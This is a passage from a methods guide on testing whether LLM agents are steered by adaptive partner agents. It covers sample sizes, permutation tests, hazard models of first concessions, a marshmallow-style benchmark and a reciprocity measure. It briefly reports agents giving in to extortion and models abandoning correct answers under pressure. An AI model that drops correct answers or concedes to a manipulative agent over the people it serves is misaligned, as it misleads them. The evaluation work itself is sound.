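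Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) make the same argument about groups of agents in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They ran groups of eight copies of a Qwen model that differed only in a private briefing document. The copies talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. Before and after these talks, each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The researchers added up how far each copy's scores had moved on five traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

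In one scenario, groups that talked moved by 1.68 points on average, and groups that had the same documents but did not talk moved by 0.76. The difference of 0.92 points was almost the same in a second scenario. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group whose members have interacted counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. A lifetime in a steering evaluation is the equivalent of such a group, so it also counts as one observation.

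Their own estimates do not show that interaction made agents in the same group more statistically alike. With m agents per group and a within-group correlation of ρ, treating the agents as independent overstates the sample size by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In the groups that talked, this factor was 1.0 in one scenario and 1.24 in the other. The highest value, 1.9, came from groups that had not interacted. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five to eight groups. The better reason to count lifetimes is that everything in a lifetime can depend on what happened earlier in it.

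Treating each lifetime as one observation limits what a small evaluation can show. Zheng and colleagues used an exact permutation test, which calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear if the condition labels were shuffled among the groups. With eight groups in one condition and five in the other, the labels can be assigned in 1,287 ways. In the first scenario, every group that talked changed more than any group that did not, and the p-value was 0.0008. With three groups in each condition, the labels can be assigned in only 20 ways, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10. A result below 0.05 requires at least four lifetimes per condition, and with only four, every steered lifetime would have to score higher than every control.

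The same study shows why the control should be as long as the steering condition. In another condition, the copies wrote privately about the budget for 30 rounds without a partner. They moved by 1.45 points, which accounts for three quarters of the difference between talking and doing nothing. The remaining 0.23 points could easily be due to chance. Comparing an agent's change over a long interaction with that of an idle agent would therefore have attributed to the partners changes that the agent's own writing could produce.

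When the steering partner is trained, the result also depends on the training run. Lee and colleagues ran the DUOS replay over 640 lifetimes, but calculated their margins of error from the averages of five separately trained rules. Cooperation dropped by 79 points, with a 95% interval from 75 to 82. A tester who trains one shaper and runs it for 30 lifetimes learns about that shaper, but not how well the training method usually works.

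### Timing a first concession

Averages are a poor way to describe events that happen at most once in a lifetime, such as an agent's first concession, because some lifetimes end before the event and the tester doesn't know when, or whether, it would have happened. Jung and colleagues recorded the round of the first defection, and if a match had none, they recorded the round after the final one. This simple method treats an agent that would never have defected like one that was about to.

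*Hazard analysis* handles such unfinished cases. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the event happens in episode t, given that it has not happened before. The probability that it still has not happened after episode t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

A lifetime counts toward each hazard only while it is running and the agent has not yet conceded. In this invented example, 30 lifetimes stop at random between blocks of ten episodes.

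| Episodes | Lifetimes without a concession so far | First concessions | Hazard | Share still without a concession | Lifetimes that stop afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 90% | 7 |
| 11–20 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 67.5% | 5 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40.5% | – |

The tester sees a first concession in 12 of 30 lifetimes, or 40%. Another 12 lifetimes stopped before episode 30 without a concession. Accounting for these, the tester estimates that about 60% of agents would concede within 30 episodes. This estimate is sound only if stopping is unrelated to the agent's behaviour, which random stopping ensures. The hazard, or the chance of a first concession among agents that have not yet conceded, also rises from block to block, as it would if the partner were gradually wearing the agent down. If the agent were simply easy to exploit, most first concessions would come at the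 start.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) applied this method to a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each step, an agent could eat a marshmallow for 1 point and leave the game, or wait. Agents that waited to the end got 2 points. In half the conditions, the agents could see what the others in their group of six had done. The experimenters also varied the age and appetite that the prompt gave each agent, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

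They ran 19,200 trajectories in 64 conditions, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At the first opportunity, 12.5% of agents ate the marshmallow. By the end, 24.1% had, which implies an average hazard of less than 1% per step after the first. Most of the risk was therefore at the first opportunity, the opposite of the pattern in the invented example.

To compare conditions, Manakina and colleagues fitted the model

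ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where α(t) lets the risk vary from step to step, each x describes a condition, and each β gives that condition's effect. Raising e to the power of β gives an odds ratio. For agents that could not see their peers, the ratio was 0.78 compared with those that could. If the hazard with visible peers were 10%, it would be about 8% without them.

The practical difference was small, since 76.3% of isolated agents waited to the end and 75.4% of the others did. It may also not hold for other models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) repeated the experiment with eight models and 84,540 trajectories, and found that seeing peers had almost no effect on how often agents ate early. It did affect their explanations, as 5% of the agents that ate early with peers visible justified it by what others had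 done.

The marshmallow model includes whether an agent could see its peers, but not what those peers had done by each step, which is the kind of detail a steering evaluation needs about the partner. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) comes closer. It treats the first round in which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure as the event, and relates the hazard of that event to features of the conversation so far. A hazard model like this could show which of a partner's messages tend to come before a first concession. It would not prove that the messages caused the concession, because a partner that adapts may choose them when the agent is already wavering.

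Hazard analysis also stops at the first event. It can't distinguish an agent that concedes once and recovers from one that keeps conceding, so the tester still needs to measure how behaviour changes from early to late in the interaction.

### How to read the result

An agent steered by its partner can earn more than before, for example by giving in to an extortioner. A tester who looked only at its payoff would record this as successful learning. But the naive learner in DUOS earned less as it cooperated more. The agent's payoff alone therefore cannot show whether a partner has steered it, so the tester should report both sides' payoffs and the change in behaviour.

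Even a clear concession is not always a mistake, because resisting helps the agent only if the partner would give way. The tester can check whether it would by having a copy of the agent refuse to concede and observing the partner's response. Some changes are desirable, such as the switch to hunting stag in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment.

An agent that doesn't change has not necessarily passed the test, since unconditional cooperators and constant defectors show no concession, escalation or carry-over with any partner. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) provides a measure, the *degree of reciprocity*, that separates them from agents that respond to their partners. It is r = p − q, where p is the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated and q is the probability that it cooperates after its partner has defected. Tit-for-tat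 has r = 1, while unconditional cooperators and constant defectors both have r = 0.

Reciprocity gives a partner a reason to cooperate. In the donation game from the LOLA example, a self-interested partner gains by cooperating only if r is above 1/3. If r is 0, the partner does best by defecting, and the agent loses the cooperation it could have had.

A tester who selected agents only for small changes under pressure might end up with agents that ignore everyone. To guard against this, the tester can measure r with a neutral partner before and after the steering lifetime. If r stays high and concessions stay low, the agent has resisted the steering partner and can still cooperate with others. If r falls towards zero, the steering partner has done damage that may not show up in the concession rate.
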